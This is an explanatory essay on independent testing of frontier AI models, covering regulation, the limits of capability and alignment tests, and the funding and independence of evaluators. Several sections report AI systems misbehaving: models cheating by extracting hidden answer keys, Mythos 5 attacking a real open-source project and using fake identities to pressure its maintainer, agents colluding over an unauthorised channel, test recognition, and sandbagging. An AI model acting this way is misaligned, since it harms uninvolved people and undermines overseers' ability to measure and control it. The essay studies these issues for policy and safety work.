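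Drug approval is the closest parallel to the FRONTIER Act's legal standard. Drug regulators ask whether benefits outweigh risks, and the bill would have verifiers make the same judgement about a model's expected benefits and catastrophic risks. Drug trials can measure both in patients, but AI testers cannot run a trial of a catastrophe, so they measure abilities that might contribute to one and estimate the rest. A drug's side effects fall mainly on the patient who agreed to take it, while the worst harms from AI would fall largely on people who never agreed to use it. The case for compulsory checks is therefore, if anything, stronger for AI than for medicines, even though the checks are much less developed.

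That mismatch makes the order of legislation important. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even hacking and weapons capabilities. It warns Congress against overriding state AI laws before a federal testing system can function, because for a time neither would be in force.

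## The case that the tests are too weak to rely on

Some people conclude instead from the missing methods that policy should not rest on these tests, whether developers volunteer for them or Congress requires them. They agree on little else. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, wants the government to leave developers alone. Some campaigners who fear that AI could cause human extinction want the government to stop developers from building the most advanced systems. Other critics want more outside testing but won't call it oversight until someone has to act on a bad result.

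### The "pseudoscience" objection

Sacks has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Eastland quotes the word without giving Sacks's reasons, and Sacks's other public remarks are mostly about who does the assessing and what the government would do with the results. In September 2026 he wrote on X that METR was too close to Anthropic to be independent. A few weeks later he said on his podcast All-In that professional auditors, not non-governmental organisations, should oversee AI, according to World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, a Chinese-language summary of a Washington Post story.

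This is hard to reconcile with the word "pseudoscience". An accounting firm can check whether a developer follows its own procedures. To judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon, the firm would have to run much the same tests as the nonprofits, and if those tests are worthless, having a more respectable firm run them won't improve them.

METR's graph shows the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR relied on a very small, biased sample of people, so the graph lends a "sheen of rigor" to a story many experts already believed. METR itself had listed several ways in which its tasks differ from real work. According to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*, METR also published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in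 June 2026, ranging from about 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how it counted the model's cheating, and said that none was robust. The science is immature, but "pseudoscience" seems the wrong word when the testers publish these problems with their own figures.

### How a pass could make things worse

Sceptics argue that weak tests can do harm because people rely on them. Testers look for dangers they already know about, in staged settings, but buyers and officials take a good result to mean that the model is safe. Legislators then feel less need for strict rules, and companies put the model to uses that nobody tested. The public could therefore end up worse off even if every result is accurate.

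The tests are narrow. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Axios that many evaluations don't measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its responses vary from prompt to prompt. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) adds that some evaluation methods grew out of efforts to market new models.

There is also good evidence that people read too much into test results, because testers keep having to correct misreadings. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had run informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, without the access a proper evaluation needed. UK AISI says that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe". Developers make the problem worse. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About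 AI* describes companies that test models on narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims about their abilities, and it warns that these claims increasingly influence regulation and the use of AI in critical systems.

The White House accord could lead to the same mistake. According to the full text in thezvi's *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, its four layers of control will give customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". The auditors will check a company's controls, but a customer could easily take that assurance as a promise about the model.

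How much harm a weak test does depends on how much a pass increases adoption. Suppose 20 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches half of those and never flags a safe one. Without the test, 10 companies adopt each model, which makes 200 adoptions of dangerous models. With the test, developers withdraw the 10 dangerous models that fail and sell the other 10. If 10 companies still adopt each model, adoptions of dangerous models fall to 100. If a pass leads 25 companies to adopt each one, they rise to 250.

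In this example, the test does more harm than good if a pass more than doubles adoption. If the test caught nine dangerous models in ten, adoption would have to grow more than tenfold. The example leaves out the benefits of wider use of the 80 safe models, which could be large. It also assumes that developers withdraw the models that fail. If they release those anyway, the test removes no danger, and any extra adoption adds to the harm.

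It is much less clear that testing weakens the pressure for stronger rules. Eastland's report says that the accord "seeks to sidestep new government rules", which fits the sceptics' account. But a Quinnipiac University poll published around the same time found that more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter limits on AI. Democrats, who won Congress in November, plan a wave of AI bills for January, including one on independent testing.

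In November, METR published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The study set off fears that AI would soon be improving itself without human help, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Review without consequences

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argued that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that companies under review should not help design it. It appeared in May 2026, when the White House was considering a review of new models that would not necessarily block any of them. Trump had planned to order an extended government review that month, but Sacks persuaded him to scrap the order in a last-minute call, and Trump later signed a slimmer version, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the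 White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained of a "voluntary" review "that no one has seen", according to The Straits Times' *Trump's tech ties come under bipartisan fire after AI agents go rogue*. David Robinson, who had recently left a senior role on OpenAI's safety team, told reporters that the accord was "no substitute for hard law", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026).

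Closer access alone does not answer this objection. When Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that a bank cannot opt out of supervision, whereas Anthropic could remove METR's staff whenever it liked. METR also had only about 35 employees to watch a company with thousands. Anthropic then announced its partnership with Accenture, which has far more staff. This addresses the staffing shortage, but the evaluators' authority remains in question unless the contract stops Anthropic from ending the arrangement when it dislikes a finding.

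Sceptics sometimes claim that no outside evaluation has ever forced a developer to hold a model back. The White House, however, has held models back. In spring 2026 it asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, and in June it told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that officials had no specific legal authority to block Mythos and no concrete threshold for doing so. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* makes a similar point about the later delay, which was partly meant to give the government time to finish building its testing framework. Officials restricted the models because they were worried about hacking, and they seem to have had no agreed test for deciding when to start or stop. This supports the sceptics' view of the tests, but it also suggests that governments will improvise if they don't have good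 ones.

### Whom evaluations serve

Campaigners who fear that AI could cause human extinction go further and argue that evaluations help the companies being tested. They say nonprofits and government institutes do part of a developer's safety work for free, and the developer can then name them in its announcements. Testers need the developer's permission to see its next model, so they have a reason to keep their criticism mild. Building tests also uses talented people and donations that could otherwise support campaigns for restrictions. The campaigners also argue that testing makes an AI race they consider reckless look supervised.

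The campaigners' main argument is that developers should have to show that their research is safe before continuing it, because experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. Under current evaluation practice, development continues unless an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. An outsider with two weeks and remote access to the model often can't show this even when the model is dangerous. A test just before release can also come too late, as it probably would have for the Hugging Face hack.

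American law had never required developers to prove that their models were safe, so evaluators did not take that burden off them. Anyone who wants such a requirement has to persuade legislators first. The United States did not require drug makers to prove that their medicines worked until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, and it could do so then because it already had an agency and earlier laws to build on. Testers who are already operating could give AI legislation a similar foundation, since a law is easier to pass when someone can carry it out. Evidence that a model has a dangerous ability may also persuade legislators who would dismiss a general warning about extinction.

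The claim about diverted effort is harder to judge, because nobody knows what the evaluators would have done instead. The campaigners have a stronger case when testers report that a model cannot yet cause a particular catastrophe. An official who doesn't follow the field may notice only the reassuring part, although the next model may be a few weeks away.

### Opposite conclusions from the same doubt

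Sacks at first preferred Hassabis's industry body to direct regulation, but by August he was calling it a regulator in disguise. In remarks quoted by the partisan site Freedom Bunker in *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said the word "self" in "self-regulatory organisation" was a fig leaf. Gyges instead calls METR's presence at Anthropic a fig leaf that would cover the lack of a regulator.

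Sacks expects compulsory approval to delay model releases while China catches up, and to protect the largest companies from competition. After the midterm elections, he added that officials would use approval to censor models by demanding changes over "disinformation" before allowing a release, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

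He would leave safety to the developers. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said of Amodei's warnings in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he wants product liability instead of an approval regime to keep the companies in check, and notes that Europe's strict liability rules take effect on 9 December.

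Liability comes after the harm, and no company could pay for the worst harms that people fear. To follow Sacks's advice, a developer must also first find out whether it can control its model, and it will use many of the same tests that outsiders do. Sacks told CBS News that he thinks the risks "can be managed", but if the tests are as poor as he says, it's hard to see how he or the developers would know. He also has a financial interest in the outcome. His investment firm holds stakes in Musk's SpaceX and many AI startups, although government ethics rules made it sell some AI holdings while he was the president's AI adviser.

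The campaigners want the government to restrict development itself, and some want a ban on building superintelligence. Among elected politicians, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, has come close to this by calling for a pause in frontier development and an agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown. Such an agency would depend on tests, as would the ban that Sanders and Casar have proposed. The campaigners' position is consistent only if they treat a worrying result as a reason to stop but don't treat a good one as permission to continue. That's a reasonable way to use a test that often misses danger and rarely raises a false alarm, but developers would have little reason to cooperate with testers whose findings could only count against them.

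The weakness of the tests cannot settle this dispute, because a test that reveals little barely changes anyone's estimate of the risk. Someone who put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and someone who put it at 1 in 5 will both keep roughly the same estimates afterwards. Sacks and the campaigners disagree about that initial estimate and about who should bear the consequences of being wrong.

### What weak tests are still good for

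Without the tests, the public would have only the developers' own statements and whatever accidents come to light. Even a failed measurement can be informative. METR had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, but it found that the model had extracted hidden source code containing the expected answers, which is useful to know about a system that companies might leave to work unsupervised. The following month, UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. METR, an organization outside OpenAI, has also investigated the Hugging Face hack.

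Testers have also been improving their methods. In November METR extended its best-known measure with longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised inflated claims about AI, welcomed the change but said that much more work was needed, according to Newsroom America. The change answers part of Witkin's complaint. It gives little support to the idea that tests must become compulsory before they improve, because no law required METR to make it.

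The better argument for a requirement is that independent testers need access and money. Hatheway wants a network of independent institutes, with their own computing power and stable funding, that could repeat companies' safety tests and publish the results. The institutes would also study matters that national security testers leave out, such as data privacy. Developers now choose which outsiders to let in, and Hatheway notes that organisations without a relationship with them often can't get full access to models and training data. A law could give outsiders that access.

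Test results help the public only if they are published. CAISI, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the center has no permanent director and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the AP that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that the center may now soften its findings to suit the industry. A law requiring developers to submit to CAISI's tests would not change any of this unless it also funded the tests and required the center to publish the results.

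## What a test result can show

Tests for dangerous abilities can show that a model has an ability more firmly than they can show that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, it has that ability, even if it later fails. If it doesn't break in, the testers learn only that it did not succeed in those attempts, with that much time and those tools. Better tests would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it, so anyone who relies on a reassuring result has to allow for it, including legislators who want to make the tests compulsory.

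Chance accounts for part of the gap. Suppose a model could break into a certain network in one attempt out of ten. Testers who ran it 12 times would see no successes about 28% of the time, while an attacker who tried 100 times would almost certainly get in. After 12 straight failures, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 22%. After 100 straight failures, they can say it is below about 3%. Both figures apply only if an attacker uses the model the way the testers did, and a determined attacker might use it better.

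### The Zero Energy result

UK AISI published a clear positive result on 1 December 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and did not expect any model released in 2026 to solve it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, gained administrative control of the network's research section in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

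Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model that succeeded half the time would succeed in all 12 runs about once in 4,000 sets.

UK AISI had not planted a weakness for the models to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A route did exist, and the review missed it. Tests of a model have the same limit, because failing to find a weakness does not show that there is none.

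The result is firm only for the conditions of the test. The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public versions. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an attack, and one of Windows' built-in defences was off. A router error also gave the models access to internal systems that UK AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. UK AISI therefore showed that the models can take over a hardened network from a foothold inside it, but not that they can get that foothold. It plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

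UK AISI thought the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in the company's safety framework. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, and advised organisations to review any risk analysis dating from 2025 or earlier. He also warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Applying the simulation's result to real companies relies partly on the NCSC's knowledge of their security, which is often worse than Zero Energy's.

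### What a failure leaves open

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A five-hour limit would have produced 12 failures. GPT-6 Astra was slower, with a median of 42.6 hours, so a one-day limit would have turned at least half of its successes into failures.

Testers limit their runs because long runs cost money and access to an unreleased model is short. In a separate study, UK AISI found that giving AI agents more computing power changed their measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and even how fast the technology appeared to advance. UK AISI also thinks its Zero Energy results could improve with larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the model.

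GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are good evidence that it is weaker than the newer models, which succeeded every time on the same test, but they don't prove that nobody could take over such a network with its help. Comparing models is often safer than claiming that one model cannot do something.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on a set of challenges involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" ones, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite", but that doesn't show that well-protected systems are out of reach, because GPT-6 Astra took over UK AISI's hardened network. The two results don't contradict each other, since Irregular used different targets.

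A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it did so undetected, the test would miss any dangerous ability the model was hiding. UK AISI has run an exercise comparing ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

Testers need to check successes as well as failures, because models often cheat, and a model that found the answer key hasn't shown the skill the question was meant to measure. Testers can settle most of these cases by reading the record of what the model did. But they can't learn from the record of a failed run what the model would have done with another week.

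A model's failure on a test is most informative when the task is much easier than the harmful act it stands in for. In 2024 UK AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive hacking ability. One way to make such an argument is to find a step that any serious attack would need, give the model generous help with it, and show that it still fails. That is reasonable evidence, but it no longer holds once a new model can manage the step or a human attacker supplies it.

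### Whether a model will misbehave

A model that can attack a network may never do so unless someone asks. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests for unprompted misbehavior as still at an early stage, because it is harder to establish whether a model will misbehave than whether it could.

UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine hacking evaluation, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions.

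In the most serious case, after failing to get protected information out of a simulated network, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and the investigators found no real-world harm.

In August the researchers were not yet sure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The model might have thought it was playing a game. UK AISI examined that explanation in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on 23 October.

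The researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall when they repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then attacked anyway. In its working notes, it wrongly concluded that targets were simulated, but it never gave wrong reasons for thinking they were real.

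These errors all made it easier for Mythos 5 to finish its task, while honest confusion would probably also have produced errors that made it harder. UK AISI calls this pattern "motivated reasoning". The finding is also evidence against any test that relies on asking a model what it would do, because Mythos 5 would often have given the right answer if asked.

Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, against 0 to 13% for three other models. These rates are useful for comparing models, but they provide little evidence of how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack from scratch, because every replay began after the model had already made substantial progress toward one. In the original evaluation, about 8% of runs contained unauthorised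 actions of any kind.

A test that finds harmful behaviour is therefore nearly as conclusive as one that finds an ability. We know, for example, that Mythos 5 will attack a real person's project under some conditions. Results that find no harmful behaviour are much harder to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed instances. The models may have had no tendency to sabotage, the researchers may have missed it, or the models may have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested.

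In April 2026 UK AISI described placing an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can do this can probably also tell when it is being tested.

UK AISI's October study found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said that they were being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of situations it takes to be real and in 2% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 50% of tests, testers will record misbehaviour in 11% of runs. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 90% of tests, they will record 3.8%. The measured rate will have fallen by about two-thirds even though the new model is just as dangerous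 in use.

eWeek reports that Anthropic's own assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. The newer model may well behave better, but it may also be better at recognising when it is being tested, and the simulation results can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. Anthropic has investigated four other incidents in which testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A bad result from such a test might overstate the danger. That is a weak defence of Mythos 5, because correcting the mistake did not change the attack rate.

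### METR's review of a good result

Anthropic relied on this sort of evidence in its *Risk Report* (2026), an August assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models. It concluded that the risk from misalignment was low because the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and its safeguards would probably catch much of the harm from lesser problems. It based this argument partly on its experience with earlier models and partly on its tests of the current ones. One limitation it listed was that its models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

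METR published a review of this argument on 20 October, titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

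These two judgements are compatible, just as a house may be safe from an incompetent burglar whether or not its locks work. But the reassurance lasts only while the model stays weak, and AI models improve quickly. Within a few months, OpenAI's models went from failing Zero Energy every time to solving it every time. Good evidence about a model's alignment could carry over, at least in part, to a more capable model trained in the same way, but evidence that a model is too weak to do much damage cannot.

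METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Even with this limited access, METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Three days later, commenting on the UK AISI incident, Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the model's behaviour immediately. The public can't check that claim, but an outsider could with the kind of access UK AISI has had when testing some developers' internal monitors.

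For METR's second review, which covered the part of the report on automated AI research, Anthropic shared much more, including a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This was a more specific conclusion about Anthropic's models than the first review reached, but the two reviews dealt with different risks, so the difference can't be clearly attributed to greater access.

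### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues designed their assurance levels around this problem. The levels differ in how long the auditors work, how much private information they see and how far they have to take the company's word. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems that still relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. The second requires deeper access, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. The highest is continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive its auditors.

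The assurance a finding needs depends on the claim it supports. UK AISI needed only the models and its own simulated network to prove that the Astra models could take over that network. OpenAI had no reason to fake the result and could not have done so in any way that mattered. Claims that a model is safe, or that a company's monitoring works, concern events that unfold over months, out of the testers' sight. To check such claims, auditors need the inside access that Brundage and colleagues ask for, and must consider whether someone has withheld information from them.

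By that measure, METR's October review belongs at or near the bottom level, since METR had one document from the company under review. The review's cautious wording fits that limited access. METR had more information for its November review, but Anthropic could still redact what METR published. In exchange, METR could disclose whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material.

### The double-blind test of Gemini

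Some limits on access exist because each side has a secret to protect. A developer will not hand over its weights because a thief could copy and run them. Testers want to keep their questions secret so the developer can't train a model on them.

A model that can answer half of a set of difficult questions will score 65% if its developer saw 30% of them in advance and the model has learned those answers. On a test of safe behaviour, the leak would make the model look safer than it is. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a developer could train its model to get the leaked questions wrong while leaving the rest of its knowledge in place.

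In August 2026 Google DeepMind tried out a double-blind evaluation, which hides the test questions from the model's developer and the model's weights from the testers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the use of cryptographically secure environments to build trust in private benchmarks.

Environments of this type usually run on processors that keep data encrypted while working on it and can issue a signed record of exactly which program ran. Each side can use this record to check that the evaluation used its secret only as agreed, without seeing the other side's secret. In principle, the record could also prove that the tested model is the one on sale, which testers who only send questions to a company's servers have to take on trust.

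The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, according to *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026). Because that is a small model from 2025, well behind Google's best, the pilot tested the method but revealed little about frontier risk. A sealed environment also does not stop a model from recognising a test, nor does it show testers how the company trained the model or uses it internally. It could make the lowest level of assurance more trustworthy, but it would not raise an assessment to the next level.

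### Severe dangers and everyday reliability

Most of this testing concerns severe misuse or loss of control over a model. UK AISI and a government unit on the future of work have also run a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity on common workplace tasks, but such work is a small part of UK AISI's output.

A company that wants a model to process invoices needs to know how often it will get them wrong with the company's own documents, software and staff. Tests for dangerous abilities are a poor guide to this because they measure the most a model can do. A model that completes a difficult task in three attempts out of twelve is alarming if the task is an attack on a power grid, but useless if the task is processing an invoice.

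UK AISI also tested the Astra models without OpenAI's usual safeguards, but customers get them with the safeguards on, and those safeguards may block legitimate work as well as attacks. The Zero Energy network was unusual too, with no cloud services and no real users. Even a company interested only in its own security would have to work out how far the result applied to it.

Small choices in a test's design can change its result. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic warned of this in advice on safety evaluations published in November 2026. Scores can shift when the questions change from multiple-choice to open-ended, or when the answer options are reordered. A model that handles a first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Counting refusals can also mislead, since a chatbot that refused every question about suicide would score well but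 fail the people who needed help. For a company putting a chatbot in front of customers, these points are probably more useful than any result about pathogens.

UK AISI's study of Mythos 5 is relevant to any company that lets AI agents work unsupervised for hours, because the model broke the rules to carry out an ordinary instruction to finish the task. A company considering such an agent would still have to measure the agent's error rate on its own invoices.

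## Who chooses, pays and controls the testers

A developer usually decides who tests its models, how long they have and what they may examine. If it also pays them, a tester that reports unfavorable findings may lose the next contract. An unpaid tester can still lose access, without which it cannot examine an unreleased model. Either pressure can affect a report without anyone lying, because a tester can soften its wording, omit a finding it cannot fully prove, or agree to avoid a subject.

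Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who has just published an unfavourable report might worry, "Is my business going to dry up?"

### Payment and free credits

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, though some decline. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), no payment depends on the result.

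METR relies mainly on donations. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. AVERI has a similar rule against cash from frontier companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Both nonprofits do accept free credits. METR charged OpenAI nothing for investigating the Hugging Face hack but used roughly $400,000 in credits. Credits seem less corrupting than cash, because they can't pay salaries and a tester has to run the model somehow. Still, METR calls its free usage "significant" and relies on it for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing it would disrupt its work.

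Accenture's case is different because Anthropic is paying it directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work was urgent, and thought the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

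On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting minimum conditions for independence. Frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. METR and AVERI appear to meet these conditions. Accenture probably fails the one about other business, since it also promotes Anthropic's products to its clients. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Accenture plans to evaluate other developers too. That would make it less dependent on Anthropic but more dependent on the industry.

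An evaluator with a clean funding policy can still have personal ties to developers. David Sacks's doubts about METR, for example, rest on its links to Anthropic's staff and investors. Few people can do this work, and many of them have worked at a developer or might want to. Koivula and Tlaie point out that a former employee may hold shares that can't be sold for years, and that assessors may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they are evaluating.

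### What a tester may publish

Contracts can restrict testers more than money does. In 2025, OpenAI published contract excerpts that require assessors to get written approval before publishing. The excerpts also make work confidential if it used a model that is still unreleased at the time of publication. A tester that found something alarming before a launch would therefore need OpenAI's consent to warn the public.

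METR's agreement to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR still told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

METR had more freedom in an earlier exercise. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, which decided which of its non-public facts could appear in the public report. The companies had no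 right to approve the public report itself. They received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

Until they approved the use of their information, the companies could also leave the exercise without METR announcing it. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether any others dropped out.

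METR openly said that its need for good relations with developers affected the text. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that were not central to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though customers choosing between them would have wanted such comparisons. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that they were wrong. But METR is a nonprofit that takes no money from developers, and it still made these concessions, so lack of payment is clearly not enough to make a tester independent.

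The Hugging Face investigation was a harder test because OpenAI had an embarrassing incident to explain. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. It could redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the models' working notes to 30, although METR's private report included more than 100.

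METR still published its findings that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice, once to give them fuller records after they complained of gaps. METR admitted that it was aware throughout that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement during drafting and redaction.

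### Evaluators inside the developer

Dario Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic to address these limits. In his September essay, he said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access, and OpenAI later said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations, who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Proposals under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second proposal would make a testing organisation with few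 staff choose between developers.

Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew had control of their own methods and conclusions. It did reserve the right to approve reports by newer evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports and said it redacted only confidential information.

Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October than earlier reports had suggested. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly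 object to these without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the second tier will get less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so Anthropic decides whether that review is published. As of mid-October, Accenture's access and publication rights were also more limited than METR's, even though Accenture was the one Anthropic was paying.

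### The OpenAI dismissals

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. The resulting dispute is partly about whether OpenAI punished people for working too closely with outside testers.

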